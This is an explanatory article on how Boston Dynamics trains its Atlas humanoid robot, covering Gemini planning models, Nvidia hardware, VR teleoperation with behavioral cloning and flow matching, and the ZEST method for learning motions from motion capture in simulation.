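Spot was the only Boston Dynamics robot in the July announcements. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) described a reasoning model that plans the steps of a task while other software controls the movements. In a demonstration, Spot fetched a popcorn snack in response to a spoken or written request, and the model used Spot's existing functions for walking and moving its arm. Rodriguez describes the same division of labor, but Spot, which has four legs, did not have to balance on two feet or fit a part into a slot.

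Hansen and Xu also tested abilities relevant to failed insertions. They asked the model to sort video frames into five levels of progress, from just started to nearly finished, and it chose the right level 57.4 percent of the time. Random guessing among five equally common levels would score 20 percent. The score treats all errors equally, so mistaking 35 percent done for 45 percent counts as much as mistaking a half-inserted cover for a finished job, although only the second error would matter much to a factory.

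On a separate test, the model had to find the moment when something important happened, such as a cup becoming full. It scored 91.3 percent and was off by 0.96 seconds on average. That may be accurate enough for deciding when to start the next step. But a part dropped from one meter hits the floor in less than half a second, so the faster software that reads the joint and force sensors has to handle slips.

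In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) announced a new version of DeepMind's models on November 10 and said it improved dexterity, reliability and safety. A useful test for Atlas would compare its performance on the same sequencing job with and without a Gemini model, including some parts it had not encountered before.

### What Nvidia's chips and software contribute

Large models need a lot of computing power, and a walking robot has to carry much of it. Boston Dynamics (2025) said in March 2025 that it was designing Atlas around Jetson Thor, a compact computer from the chipmaker Nvidia. According to the company, Thor lets Atlas run complex AI models alongside its own controllers for balance and handling. The Robot Report adds that Thor manages the large flow of data inside the robot.

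NVIDIA designed Thor to run reasoning and action models on the robot, with less dependence on remote data centers, and lists Gemini among the model families it supports. The main benefit is less delay. If Atlas moved its hand at half a meter per second while waiting 0.2 seconds for an answer over the network, the hand would travel 10 cm, several times the margin in the engine-cover example. Atlas could tolerate that delay when working out which container to visit next.

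Nvidia and Boston Dynamics are also working on security and functional safety (design that keeps a machine safe when a part fails), according to Automation World's *Boston Dynamics Working with Nvidia on Next-Gen Humanoid Robots* (2025).

Boston Dynamics calls itself an early adopter of Isaac GR00T, Nvidia's development platform for humanoid robots. Nvidia also uses the GR00T name for a series of ready-made AI models, but adopting the platform does not mean that one of those models controls Atlas. The Nvidia contributions that Boston Dynamics named in March 2025 were the Thor computer and Isaac Lab, the software in which Atlas practices new skills in simulation.

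## Learning from virtual reality demonstrations

Atlas found an engine cover by comparing its camera image with a digital model of the part. Nobody can supply such a model for a half-tied knot, so Boston Dynamics teaches tasks like knot-tying by demonstration. CBS filmed one of these lessons in Waltham. Kevin Bergamin, a machine learning scientist at the company, wore a virtual reality headset and directly controlled Atlas, guiding its hands and arms, according to The American Bazaar. CBS News reported that the tasks were stacking cups and tying a knot.

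### What the cup and knot lesson produced

Bergamin did the task himself during the session by controlling the robot, and the learning comes later. The Robot Report quoted Kuindersma as saying on the programme that an operator who can do a task several times "generates data that we can use to train the robot's AI models". Both outlets wrote that the operator guides the robot until it succeeds, which makes it sound as though Atlas improved during the session.

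In *How to Train Your Robot*, Potter (2026) calls this form of imitation learning behavioral cloning. For each recorded moment, the network predicts the next action, and training reduces the difference between that prediction and what the person did. The American Bazaar called Bergamin's lesson supervised learning, the general term for training on examples that come with the right answer. Here the right answers are Bergamin's actions, including his mistakes.

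A one-minute recording of cup stacking, sampled 30 times per second, contains 1,800 examples. But they are nearly all alike, with the same cups on the same table in the same light. An operator usually adds more to the training data by moving the cups before recording again than by repeating the same arrangement.

Accounts of the broadcast do not report whether Atlas later stacked the cups or tied the knot on its own. A learned policy had already tied rope on the company's test stand, which has no legs, so the method can work for knots at least when the robot does not have to balance.

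### Headset, controllers and trackers

The headset shows the operator a stereoscopic view from the cameras in Atlas's head, and software redraws the view to match where the operator is looking. It also overlays the robot's state, current targets and sensor readings. The operator wears a tracker on the chest and holds a controller in each hand, which steers the robot's hand on that side.

The mapping is one to one, so when the operator's hand moves 1 centimeter, Atlas's hand does too. With a joystick, the operator would have to think about which lever does what, and tying a knot takes two hands moving together. One-to-one mapping lets people largely rely on the coordination they already have.

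The first version let an operator make Atlas crouch to reach the floor or stretch up to a high shelf, but could not move the robot's feet. Boston Dynamics then added a tracker for each foot, so that Atlas's stance and steps follow the operator's. For example, when opening a tote on the ground, Atlas has to spread its feet and bend its knees to reach the items at the bottom without hitting the sides. An operator can now make it do this by taking the same stance.

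The underlying model predictive controller keeps the robot balanced. Otherwise, the operator would have to balance a 200-pound machine without being able to feel it tip.

One-to-one control also limits what an operator can teach Atlas. Boston Dynamics wrote of its method, "If you can demonstrate it, the robot can learn it," but an operator with a tracker on the chest cannot demonstrate the 180-degree turn that Atlas can make at the waist. Playter told CBS News that robots should go beyond what people can do, but a policy that only copies people will make little use of joints that people do not have.

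### Why grip force is hard to teach

The learned policy that Boston Dynamics described in August 2025 sends the hands joint positions, meaning how far each finger should bend, but no force commands. This helps explain why Kuindersma still counted grip force among the obstacles.

A position command controls the squeeze only indirectly. If the policy commands the fingers to close to 6 centimeters around a cup 7 centimeters wide, they cannot reach that position, so they press on the cup. How hard they press depends on how strongly the motors push toward the target position and how much the cup gives, so the same command could hold a metal plate securely but crush a paper cup.

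Operators also lack a sense of touch. Potter lists this among the main drawbacks of teleoperation and says it limits the quality of data on fine handling. Boston Dynamics partly compensates by relaying readings from the touch sensors to the operator through the headset display and vibrations in the controllers.

That substitute may create another problem. The company lists camera images and proprioception as the inputs of its August 2025 policy and does not mention touch. If an operator stops squeezing because the controller vibrates, the recording shows that the operator stopped but not why. The network then has to predict when to stop from the images and finger positions alone. Boston Dynamics says the headset gives operators the same information as the policy, but its own description suggests that operators get more information about touch.

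The company may have changed this since. Kuindersma told CBS that the finger sensors send information to Atlas's neural network so that it can learn the right pressure. In August 2025, Boston Dynamics still listed force control with touch feedback as future research.

### The Spot Workshop task

Boston Dynamics gave its fullest account of learning from demonstrations when it described Spot Workshop, a task developed with Toyota Research Institute. Atlas clears away parts for Spot robots. It takes legs from a cart, folds them and puts them on a shelf. It then takes face plates from the cart, pulls out a bin on the bottom shelf and puts the plates in it. When the cart is empty, Atlas turns to a blue bin behind it and moves the remaining parts by the handful into a tilt truck (a wheeled tub).

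As in parts sequencing, Atlas has to tell parts apart, walk between containers and put each part where it belongs. But it does not have to arrange them in the order of the cars on an assembly line, and dropping a handful into a tub takes much less accuracy than fitting an engine cover into a narrow slot.

One network controlled Atlas through all of this, in a video that Boston Dynamics says is uncut. The network began each of the three parts of the task only when it received a new written instruction. The instructions are necessary because a camera image alone can be ambiguous. While legs and face plates are both on the cart, the same image could be the start of either job.

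Toyota Research Institute (2025) stressed that the network directly controls the whole robot and treats hands and feet almost identically, whereas earlier humanoids usually had separate controllers for walking and for the arms. The balance controller still turns the network's targets into movement, so the control is not fully direct. Using one network for the whole body lets the robot learn stepping and reaching from the same set of demonstrations. If an operator always widened the stance before reaching into the bin, the network can copy the two movements as a single sequence.

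### Collecting and checking the recordings

Operators collected the demonstrations on real robots and in simulation. Boston Dynamics has not published how many demonstrations it needed for Spot Workshop or how long they took. Oitzman (2025) first reported 20 hours of teleoperation data in *From teleoperation to autonomy*, then corrected the article to say that the company had collected more, without giving a new total.

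Toyota's research team wrote in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) that behavioral cloning can produce complex skills from hundreds to thousands of demonstrations. If a task took two minutes and needed 500 demonstrations, an operator would spend nearly 17 hours in the headset, not counting the time needed to put the parts back after each demonstration.

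Staff then review the recordings, discard poor ones and tell the operators what to do differently. Boston Dynamics says it "heavily relied" on its software for this and that high-quality demonstrations were critical for getting policies that worked. Staff also label the recordings. The company does not describe the labels, but they must at least connect the written instructions with the behavior, or the network could not learn what "put the face plates in the bin" refers to.

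Every minute of teleoperation data requires a robot and a person, so discarding it is expensive. Potter believes that only a fraction of this data, across the industry, ends up being useful for training. But there is good reason to be strict, because a network trained to copy will also copy hesitation and clumsy grasps. Operators who use very different techniques can also cause trouble, even if each technique works.

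### What goes into the network and what comes out

The network has 450 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This is small by current standards, since large language models have many billions. The network receives images from the head cameras 30 times a second, readings from Atlas's joints and the written instruction. It uses a short history of these observations, which can show motion that a single image cannot.

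The outputs are positions for the finger joints of both hands, the sideways turn of the neck, and the position and orientation of the torso, each hand and each foot. Each gripper has 7 degrees of freedom, so the fingers need 14 numbers and the neck needs one more. If position and orientation take three numbers each, the torso, hands and feet add 30, for a total of 45 numbers per action, although Boston Dynamics may encode orientation differently.

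Boston Dynamics says Atlas has 50 degrees of freedom. The Robot Report's *Boston Dynamics and TRI use large behavior models to train Atlas humanoid* (2025) gives 78, though it otherwise follows the company's description closely. Either way, the network does not need to command every joint. If it sets where a hand should be, the balance controller can calculate how to bend the elbow.

The network predicts a run of future actions at once, which researchers call an action chunk. *RA-VLA* (2026), a paper about another robot policy, defines this kind of prediction as

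A = [a_t, a_t+1, …, a_t+h−1] = π(V, L, s)

Here π is the policy, V the camera images, L the instruction and s the robot's sensor data about its own body. The chunk A contains h actions, starting with the one for the current time, t. For Atlas, h is 48 and each action has 45 numbers, so each chunk contains 2,160 numbers.

Unlike the engine-cover system, this network turns images directly into movement commands and needs no digital model of a Spot leg. That saves preparation but makes faults harder to trace. When the engine-cover system misses, an engineer can check whether its position estimate was wrong, but the new network doesn't produce one.

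### Flow matching

Training the network to output the demonstrated chunk directly can fail because people do the same thing in different ways. Suppose a cup stands between Atlas's hand and its target. In half the recordings the operator passes 10 centimeters to the left of the cup's center, and in the other half 10 centimeters to the right. Call these positions −10 and +10. A network trained to minimize its average squared error would output 0, halfway between them, and the hand would hit the cup.

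Flow matching avoids this by training the network to gradually turn random numbers into a plausible chunk. Boston Dynamics says it used a flow-matching objective but published no equation, so the following is the standard form, which may differ in detail from the company's.

For each training example, the computer takes a demonstrated chunk A and generates a chunk z of the same size from random noise. It picks a number m between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

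x = (1 − m) z + m A

When m is 0, x is pure noise, and when m is 1, x is the demonstration. The straight line from the noise to the demonstration has the direction A − z. The network receives the mixture x, the value of m and the robot's observations o (the images, instruction and joint readings together), and has to predict that direction. If v is its prediction, the standard loss is

Loss = average of |v(x, m, o) − (A − z)|²

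Training adjusts the parameters to reduce this loss over a very large number of examples.

On the robot, the software has no demonstration to aim for. It starts with fresh noise, uses the network to compute a direction, moves the noise a short way in that direction and repeats the process. After several steps, the noise has become a chunk of actions that suits the current scene.

The cup example shows why this works better. Suppose the noise values lie mostly between −3 and 3, and halfway through the process, at m = 0.5, the value for the hand's position is 4.5. In training, a mixture of 4.5 could come from noise of −1 and a demonstration at +10, since half of each adds up to 4.5. It could also come from a demonstration at −10, but only with noise of 19, which practically never occurs. The network therefore learns to output a direction toward +10. That direction is 10 − (−1) = 11, and moving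 along it for the remaining half gives 4.5 + 5.5 = 10. Some other random starts would lead to −10, which also takes the hand around the cup.

Because the network generates all 48 actions together, the hand also does not switch between left and right from one moment to the next. It could change sides at the next prediction, but by then the camera images show the hand already moving around the left, and few demonstrations would include a switch from that position.

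Flow matching is closely related to diffusion, which also turns noise into data and is used in many image generators. Toyota built its earlier robot policies on diffusion. Boston Dynamics calls its network a diffusion transformer, after that technique and the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. *ManiFlow* (2025) compared its method with a diffusion policy and a flow matching policy.

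### Timing and speed

At 30 actions per second, a chunk of 48 actions covers 1.6 seconds. Atlas generally carries out the first 24, which takes 0.8 seconds, and then the network replaces the other 24 with a new prediction from fresh images.

The unused actions may still be useful. Predicting further ahead than the robot will move probably encourages movements that work toward a goal, and the robot could continue with the old prediction if a new one arrives late. But waiting between predictions slows the robot's reactions. If a part slips just after a prediction, the network may not respond for most of a second, and a part falling from waist height would already be on the floor. The balance controller runs separately, so Atlas can stay upright without waiting for the next chunk.

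Each predicted action comes with the time at which the robot should perform it. Boston Dynamics can therefore speed up a finished policy by shortening the time between actions, with no further training. The table shows the effect of this change if Atlas still carries out 24 actions from each chunk.

| Speed | Time covered by 48 actions | Time to carry out 24 | Predictions per second | Acceleration compared with normal speed |
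|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.6 s | 0.8 s | 1.25 | 1 |
| 1.5 times | 1.07 s | 0.53 s | 1.9 | 2.25 times |
| Double | 0.8 s | 0.4 s | 2.5 | 4 times |
| Triple | 0.53 s | 0.27 s | 3.75 | 9 times |

Acceleration rises fastest, because at double speed the hand has to reach twice the velocity in half the time, which takes four times the acceleration. Accelerating a 10 kg tire sideways at 1 meter per second squared takes 10 newtons. The same movement takes 40 newtons at double speed and 90 at triple speed, which is almost the tire's weight. A grip that was firm enough during the demonstration may fail at the higher speeds.

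Some motions also stay at their original speed. A dropped part falls no faster, and a swinging lid takes just as long to settle. The network's camera images also differ from those in the training data, because the arms now move twice as far between one image and the next as they did in the recordings.

Boston Dynamics found that it could generally run policies 1.5 to 2 times faster on both the full robot and the test stand without significantly affecting their performance, but it published no measurements of the effect. The company also filmed a task at triple speed but did not include that speed in the range it recommends.

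The company concluded that Atlas can sometimes work faster than a person can teleoperate it. This is a lower standard than matching a factory worker, because people usually work more slowly in a headset than with their own hands. A policy running at double speed could be faster than the person who demonstrated the task and still be slower than someone doing the job directly.

### How small errors grow

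A network that imitates people well on average can still fail badly over a long task, because its actions affect its later inputs. During a demonstration, the operator keeps the hand close to a good path, so the recordings mostly show what to do from there. If the network moves the hand slightly off that path, the next image differs a little from anything in the training data. The next prediction is then likely to be worse, which moves the hand further away.

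For example, if the hand starts 1 millimeter off and each prediction makes the error 10 percent larger, the error grows to 21 millimeters after 32 predictions, or about 26 seconds at normal speed (1.1³² ≈ 21). That is about the couple of centimeters that Boston Dynamics considers enough to make an inserted part jam or fall.

Now suppose the policy has learned to correct itself. Each prediction removes half of the existing error but adds a new error of 1 millimeter, so the total never exceeds 2 millimeters, however long the task lasts. This policy does better because its training data included examples of getting back to the path, although it is no more precise at any single step than the policy in the first case.

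Action chunks probably also help, by giving the network fewer chances to start a drift. It makes 1.25 predictions a second, instead of the 30 it would need if it predicted each action separately. But the network cannot correct Atlas partway through a chunk, so very long chunks would let a drift grow before the network could respond.

Tasks and surroundings in a factory change throughout the day. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models* describes policies cloned from demonstrations of one task as brittle when the task or surroundings differ from the training data.

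### Demonstrating how to recover

Boston Dynamics ran into this problem with Spot Workshop. The first versions of the policy could not respond properly when a part fell on the ground or the lid of the bin closed. Operators demonstrated how to recover from such events, and the company added the recordings to the training data and retrained the network. Engineers did not write a rule for detecting a closed lid. According to Boston Dynamics, the new policies could handle these events with no change to the algorithm.

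An operator could record such an example by starting with a part already on the floor, then picking it up and returning to the job. Leaving out the drop makes sense because if many recordings began with the operator fumbling a part, the network would learn the fumble along with the recovery.

Recovering from drops can greatly increase the share of long tasks that a robot finishes. Suppose a job involves 30 grasps and Atlas drops the part in 5 percent of them. If any drop ends the run, Atlas will finish about 21 percent of its runs (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). If it recovers from nine drops out of ten, it will finish about 86 percent (0.995³⁰ ≈ 0.86) without any improvement in its grasp.

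Toyota Research Institute described how researchers deliberately closed the lid of a box and slid the box across the floor during filming. These interruptions make the video more convincing than a run in which everything stays in place. But Boston Dynamics had given a closing lid as an example of what its operators taught Atlas to handle. A successful response shows that the teaching worked, but it is much weaker evidence of how Atlas would handle problems nobody had demonstrated, such as a torn bag or two parts stuck together.

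Boston Dynamics argues that programming new handling skills "no longer requires an advanced degree and years of experience". That may be true for the person in the headset, but somebody still has to notice how the policy fails, decide which failures deserve more demonstrations, and check that the new training has not made an old skill worse. Rare faults are especially awkward because ordinary recordings hardly ever include them. If a supplier packs a part upside down once in a thousand times, staff will have to think of that case and stage it.

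### Sharing data between robots and simulation

Recording on Atlas alone would be slow, so Boston Dynamics pools demonstrations from different machines. The test stand is mechanically the same as Atlas's upper body and runs the same software. Its policy uses the same inputs and outputs, except those for the torso and legs. By the count above, each action takes 27 numbers on the stand, compared with 45 on the full robot. A recording of the stand tying rope can therefore help train Atlas's hands, even though it has no data on foot placement.

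The company also used data from Toyota Research Institute under the name "TRI Ramen". It reasons that a network trained on many tasks can learn what they have in common, such as how an object looks when the fingers are around it. Russ Tedrake, who leads Toyota's work on large behavior models, said that stronger models need fewer demonstrations for each new skill. The Atlas announcement includes no numbers on this, but Toyota had published controlled trials of the idea the month before.

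Operators also record demonstrations in simulation. They can use the same headset to steer a simulated Atlas because the company uses the same control software and data format for the real and simulated robots. The simulated robot still copies a person, unlike in reinforcement learning, but nobody has to put the parts back between demonstrations.

Simulated images and contacts never match reality exactly. Boston Dynamics addresses this partly by co-training, or training on simulated and real recordings together. The real recordings show the network how scenes look and how objects behave, while the simulated ones add variety.

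### How the company tests its policies

After each round of training, Boston Dynamics runs the policy through a set of test tasks in simulation and on the robots. It uses the results to help decide which demonstrations to record next and which changes to the network to keep. For example, if a new policy often misses face plates near the edge of the cart, operators can record more demonstrations with plates there. The company has studied dozens of tasks and calls confident comparison between policies "the key ingredient to making steady progress".

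It did not publish the results of those comparisons. The August 2025 post does not include success rates or the number of attempts for Spot Workshop, the recoveries or the tasks on the test stand.

The uncut video proves that Atlas completed the whole sequence at least once, which is harder than completing three short clips. It cannot show how many runs came before. In the example with 30 grasps, even the robot that never recovered from a drop would finish about one run in five, so a film crew could expect a perfect take within a morning.

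## Learning jumping jacks from a motion-capture suit

An operator in a headset cannot easily steer Atlas through a jump, so Boston Dynamics teaches it athletic movements by recording a person doing them. For the CBS programme, Whitaker put on a motion-capture suit, which tracks the wearer's limbs with sensors, and did jumping jacks for Atlas to learn. He also walked and gestured, according to The Robot Report.

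When Bergamin taught Atlas to stack cups, he was controlling the robot, so the recordings contained the correct actions and a network could copy them. The suit recorded only how Whitaker moved, not which motor commands would make a 200-pound robot move the same way. Atlas had to learn those commands by trial and error in simulation, with Whitaker's movement as the target.

### Six hours with 4,000 simulated robots

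More than 4,000 digital copies of Atlas practiced for six hours, according to The American Bazaar. The simulation made the task harder with slippery floors, slopes and stiff joints. TechRadar's *How human motion is fueling the robot revolution* describes the CBS footage, in which thousands of virtual robots do jumping jacks at once. Many get it right, while some stumble or fall.

In the usual form of this training, all the copies run the same policy, and every few seconds the software pools their results, adjusts the policy and gives every copy the new version. If one copy slips on a slope and another lands safely, the software uses both results to improve the shared policy rather than picking a winner.

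If the simulation ran at real speed, 4,000 copies practicing for six hours would have accumulated 24,000 robot-hours. A single robot would need 1,000 days of nonstop practice to match that. The coverage does not report the simulation's speed, so the true total could be higher or lower. The six hours may also have covered more than jumping jacks, because The Robot Report says the training used data from the whole session, which included the walking and gestures.

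### The ZEST method

Boston Dynamics has not published the details of Whitaker's session, but it has helped publish a similar method. In February 2025, it began working on Atlas with the Robotics and AI Institute (RAI Institute), partly to get movements learned in simulation to work on the real robot. Boston Dynamics' video *Walk, Run, Crawl, RL Fun*, from the following month, showed Atlas using policies trained by reinforcement learning to follow human motion capture and animation.

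In 2026 researchers from the two organizations described a fuller version called ZEST (Zero-shot Embodied Skill Transfer). "Zero-shot" means the policy goes from the simulator to the physical robot without further training. *Science Robotics* published the work, according to Internet Info Agency's *Researchers Develop New Framework to Teach Three Robots Dynamic Movements* (2026).

The set-up CBS filmed resembles the one the ZEST researchers used, though jumping jacks are not among the skills they reported. Whitaker wore an Xsens suit, according to Xsens' *From Human Motion to Factory Skills*, and the ZEST researchers also used Xsens equipment, along with a camera-based system. They listed 4,096 simulated robots in their settings, which fits the "more than 4,000" in the broadcast.

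Those settings also allow a rough check on the 24,000 robot-hours. One ZEST experiment ran about 7,000 rounds in 10 hours. If each round contained 245,760 actions lasting 0.02 seconds each, the total was about 9,600 robot-hours. (The settings are inconsistent about the size of a round, and the smaller size gives about 3,800.) At real speed, 4,096 robots would have logged nearly 41,000 hours in those 10 hours, so each simulated robot moved at less than a quarter of real speed. At the same rate, six hours of training on Whitaker's jumping jacks would produce at most about 5,700 robot-hours, well below 24,000, although Boston Dynamics may have used more computers.

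Xsens lists learning "faster than real-time" as an advantage of simulation. That holds for all the simulated robots combined, even if each one runs slower than real time.

RAI Institute's *Reinforcement Learning Accelerates Humanoid Behavior Production* (2025) says that each of the earlier Atlas maneuvers used data from about 150 million runs of the simulator, but it doesn't define a run. That is about 830 hours of practice if a run is one step of 0.02 seconds, or more than 400,000 hours if it is a complete 10-second attempt.

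### Fitting a person's movement to the robot

Atlas cannot use a person's joint angles directly because its limbs have different proportions and its joints turn about different axes. Engineers must first retarget the recording, which means finding the nearest equivalent movement for the robot's body.

ZEST first fits the recorded motion to an intermediate skeleton that has human-like joints but proportions close to the robot's. It marks matching places on the person and the skeleton, such as the head, hands, pelvis, knees and feet, and searches for the poses that bring the two sets of marks closest together over the whole recording. It then transfers those poses to Atlas's joints, without letting the robot's limbs pass through each other or the floor.

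Resizing a person's recorded jump to fit a robot also changes how long the jump should take. A jump that raises the body by 20 centimeters takes 0.40 seconds from take-off to landing. If the software enlarges the movement by 10 percent to suit a bigger robot, the jump becomes 22 centimeters high and should take 0.42 seconds. With the original timing, the robot would have to fall faster than gravity allows. ZEST therefore adjusts size and timing together.

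The retargeted recording can still be physically impossible for Atlas. It describes positions but not forces, so it may require a joint to push harder than its motor can, or leave the robot off balance. Xsens describes retargeting as the step that enforces balance, but in ZEST the policy has to learn to balance during training.

The researchers sometimes filmed people with a handheld phone instead of using a suit, then reconstructed the movement in three dimensions with software. The reconstructions were jittery and the feet slid along the ground, but converting a clip took only minutes. The researchers could film a movement in the morning, train during the day and run it on the robot that evening. For movements no person can make, animators posed a digital robot by hand. In one such sequence, Atlas turned its back joint around during a handstand.

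### What the policy senses and what it commands

Fifty times a second, the ZEST policy receives the robot's joint angles and speeds, how fast its torso is turning, the direction of gravity and the policy's previous command. It also receives the next target pose from the recording, along with the body's target height and speed. ZEST controls 30 joints on Atlas, so these inputs come to 136 numbers.

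The policy gets no camera images or measurements of the robot's position in the room. The researchers also left out the estimates of forward speed and foot contact that robot controllers often use, because these estimates can arrive late or depend on assumptions about the floor. They suspect the policy can infer most of this information from its previous command. If it commanded the knee to straighten and the knee barely moved, the foot is probably on the ground.

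The ZEST network has about 240,000 parameters, based on the dimensions the researchers give. The network that Atlas used for Spot Workshop is almost 2,000 times larger, but it has to interpret images and written instructions, while the ZEST network only has to keep one body close to a known movement.

It does not work out each joint angle from nothing. The software takes the angle in the recording, q_ref, and adds a correction:

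q_cmd = q_ref + s·a

Here a is the policy's output for that joint, and s is a fixed scale of 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20. Hips and knees generally get the larger scales because they carry more load. The wrists can mostly follow the recording unchanged.

A simpler controller at each joint turns q_cmd into torque, or turning force. In its standard form, the formula is

torque = K_p (q_cmd − q) − K_d q̇

where q is the joint's present angle and q̇ its speed. The first term pulls the joint toward the commanded angle like a spring. The second resists movement, so that the joint does not swing past the target. The researchers set the two strengths from the joint's inertia I, its resistance to being turned, and a chosen response speed ω:

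K_p = I ω²  and  K_d = 2 I ω

With these values, an unloaded joint moves to its target as quickly as it can without overshooting. A higher ω makes the joint respond faster, but too high a value makes the robot unreliable and slows the simulation.

The policy has to correct the recording because the spring produces torque only when the joint is away from its commanded angle. Suppose that I is 1 and ω is 10, in standard units, so that K_p is 100 newton-meters per radian. A knee that needs 10 newton-meters to hold up the body must then be 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, away from the commanded angle. If the policy commanded the recorded angle, the knee would sag by that amount. The policy can learn to command 0.1 radians past the recorded angle, which with a scale of 0.20 means an output of 0.5.

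### The reward for staying close

At each step, a simulated robot earns a reward with three parts:

r_total = r_track + r_reg + r_survival

The tracking part, r_track, measures how closely the robot follows the recording. It has seven terms, covering the body's position, orientation and two kinds of speed, the joint angles, and the positions and orientations of important body parts. Each term has the form

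exp(−¼ · error² / σ²)

which equals 1 for a perfect match and falls toward 0 as the error grows. The constant σ sets how much error to tolerate. For the body's position it is 0.4 meters, so a robot 10 centimeters from its proper place still earns 98 percent of the points for that term. At 40 centimeters it earns 78 percent, and at 80 centimeters only 37 percent.

This leniency is useful because the recordings contain mistakes. If a reconstructed video shows a planted foot sliding sideways, a robot that keeps its foot still loses very few points. A strict reward would push the policy to copy the slide and perhaps fall.

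The second part, r_reg, deducts points for jerky commands, high acceleration and exceeding joint or motor limits. The survival reward adds one point for every step the robot keeps going. Perfect tracking is worth seven, so a robot cannot do well by standing still. The simulator ends an attempt when the robot strays too far from the recording or hits something too hard, and the robot loses everything it could have earned in the rest of the movement.

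Training aims to maximize the sum of these rewards, with each reward's weight reduced by 1 percent for every step of delay. A reward one second (50 steps) away therefore counts for about 61 percent as much as an immediate one (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). Because later rewards still count, training for jumping jacks favors takeoffs that lead to good landings.

A second network, called the critic, predicts how much reward will follow from the robot's present state. Training makes actions more likely when they lead to more reward than the critic predicted. The critic can use information that only a simulator has, such as the robot's exact speed and the force on each foot. The physical robot does not need these measurements because it does not need the critic.

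### Extra practice on difficult parts

ZEST starts attempts at a jumping jack partway through the recording, including in mid-air. If every attempt started from standing, the robot would keep falling at take-off early in training and would hardly ever practice landing.

Starting points chosen evenly would waste time on parts the policy has already mastered. The researchers therefore divided the recordings into segments of up to four seconds and kept a failure score, f, for each one. After each attempt, the software updates the score of the segment where the attempt started:

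new f = 0.995 · old f + 0.005 · (1 − s)

Here s measures how well the robot followed the recording, from 0 to 1. A single attempt changes the score very little, so only persistent failure raises it much.

The software then picks segments with higher scores more often. In a library of 50 segments, the formula makes one with a score of 0.6 about seven times as likely to be picked as one with a score of 0.1. The software also spreads 15 percent of its choices evenly over all segments. Otherwise, the policy might forget easy movements while it practices hard ones.

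### A temporary helping hand

For cartwheels and backflips, starting partway through the motion was not enough, because early in training the simulated robot fell almost at once from most starting points. The researchers added a force on its torso to steady it and turn it the right way. They compare this to a gymnastics coach who gradually gives a student less support.

The strength of the help, β, depends on a running average of how well the robot follows that segment, written ŝ:

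β = 1 − ŝ/0.8, but never below 0 or above 0.6

When ŝ is 0.4, the robot gets half of the calculated support, and once ŝ reaches 0.8, it gets none. The force is capped at 60 percent of the robot's weight, so the policy always has to support part of the weight. The finished policy must work without this force because the physical robot has no such support.

The researchers found they could often reduce or remove the help for simpler movements. These may well include jumping jacks, which keep the body upright.

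### Results on the physical Atlas

The researchers reported 13 skills on the physical Atlas. Eight came from motion capture, including jogging, rolling, crawling on the forearms, a cartwheel and a breakdance. A soccer kick and three dances came from phone videos, and a handstand came from animation. Training took about 10 hours per skill on one graphics processor.

Every hardware test used a policy trained for a single skill. Atlas therefore needs one policy to do a cartwheel and another to jog, and the results do not show it choosing between skills or joining them.

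The table gives errors for some of these skills, converted from radians to degrees. Body tilt error is the difference between the orientation of the robot's body and that in the recording.

| Skill on Atlas | Source of the movement | Average joint error | Largest joint error | Average body tilt error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | Motion capture | 3.3° | 28° | 1.7° |
| Jog | Motion capture | 2.3° | 37° | 3.4° |
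| Army crawl | Motion capture | 5.9° | 37° | 4.3° |
| Cartwheel | Motion capture | 4.8° | 39° | 3.7° |
| Breakdance | Motion capture | 4.5° | 47° | 7.6° |
| First dance | Phone video | 2.9° | 44° | 2.2° |
| Handstand | Animation | 4.2° | 54° | 4.7° |

The dance taken from a phone video was about as accurate as the walk, so a studio recording is not essential. The large maximum errors are less serious than they look because some recordings require movements the robot cannot physically make, and the policy briefly departs from them to stay upright.

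A more serious limitation is that the averages cover only successful trials. They measure how closely Atlas followed the movements it completed, but not how often it failed. A policy that made Atlas fall on half its cartwheels could have the same average error as one that never made it fall.

The researchers repeated some tests on the G1, a smaller humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree. Starting from nearly the same position each time, it climbed onto a box and back down, succeeding in all five attempts at each movement. Five attempts are too few to establish a success rate. In further tests, the G1 succeeded every time it started within 10 centimeters of the expected distance and about 17 degrees of the expected direction, which was the range it had practiced. Beyond that range it sometimes failed, because it could not see the box and so could not correct for a bad start.

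### Comparison with the older controller

The ZEST researchers also compared learned movement with model predictive control, the method behind the older Atlas's parkour. In simulation, they tested a model predictive controller developed at Boston Dynamics against a learned policy trained on all 13 Atlas skills together.

| Movement | Joint error with model predictive control | Joint error with the learned policy |
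|---|---|---|
| Walk | 2.7° | 3.2° |
| Jog | 6.7° | 4.4° |
| Cartwheel | 13.6° | 5.0° |
| Handstand | Failed | 8.4° |
| Roll on all fours | Failed | 4.9° |
| Second dance | Failed | 5.5° |

The older method was slightly better at walking and worse at everything else. It needs a schedule of when each hand and foot touches the ground, and much of its trouble came from extracting that schedule from the recordings. This is easy for a walk, but in the second dance, the feet slid in the reconstructed video and the schedule came out wrong. The jog's schedule had similar errors even after extensive manual correction.

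The comparison left out crawling on the forearms and the forward roll because the older controller could handle contact only at the hands and feet. That limit matters when a robot holds a bulky load against its chest. More tuning might have made some of the failed movements work, so the results mainly show that learning saves labor.

Learning 13 skills together may also make the robot less accurate at some of them. The combined policy had an error of 8.4 degrees on the handstand in simulation, compared with 4.2 degrees for the single-skill policy on the physical robot. On the second dance, the errors were 5.5 and 3.1 degrees. They were almost the same for walking and the cartwheel. Simulated and physical tests are not strictly comparable. But a factory robot will need many skills, so a drop in accuracy on the hardest ones would be a problem.

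### Which parts of the method mattered

The researchers trained policies on 15 movements in simulation, removing one feature at a time to find out what each contributed. They tested each policy 10,000 times per movement, with random pushes and changes in friction and weight.

Without the assisting force, a policy needed 20 hours to do about as well as the full method did in 10. Without the extra practice on hard segments, the policy succeeded less often because it trained on them too little. Training the critic without the simulator's extra information also produced worse policies.

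The worst results came from making the policy output complete joint angles instead of corrections to the recording. An untrained network produces outputs near zero. Used as corrections, these let the robot start out roughly following the recording, but used as complete angles, they make all the joints lurch toward zero, and the robot falls before it can learn anything useful.

Adding either the last 0.4 seconds of sensor readings or the next 0.4 seconds of the recording to the policy's input slowed learning or stopped it altogether. The researchers caution that a different kind of network might use the extra information better.

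### Slopes and slippery floors

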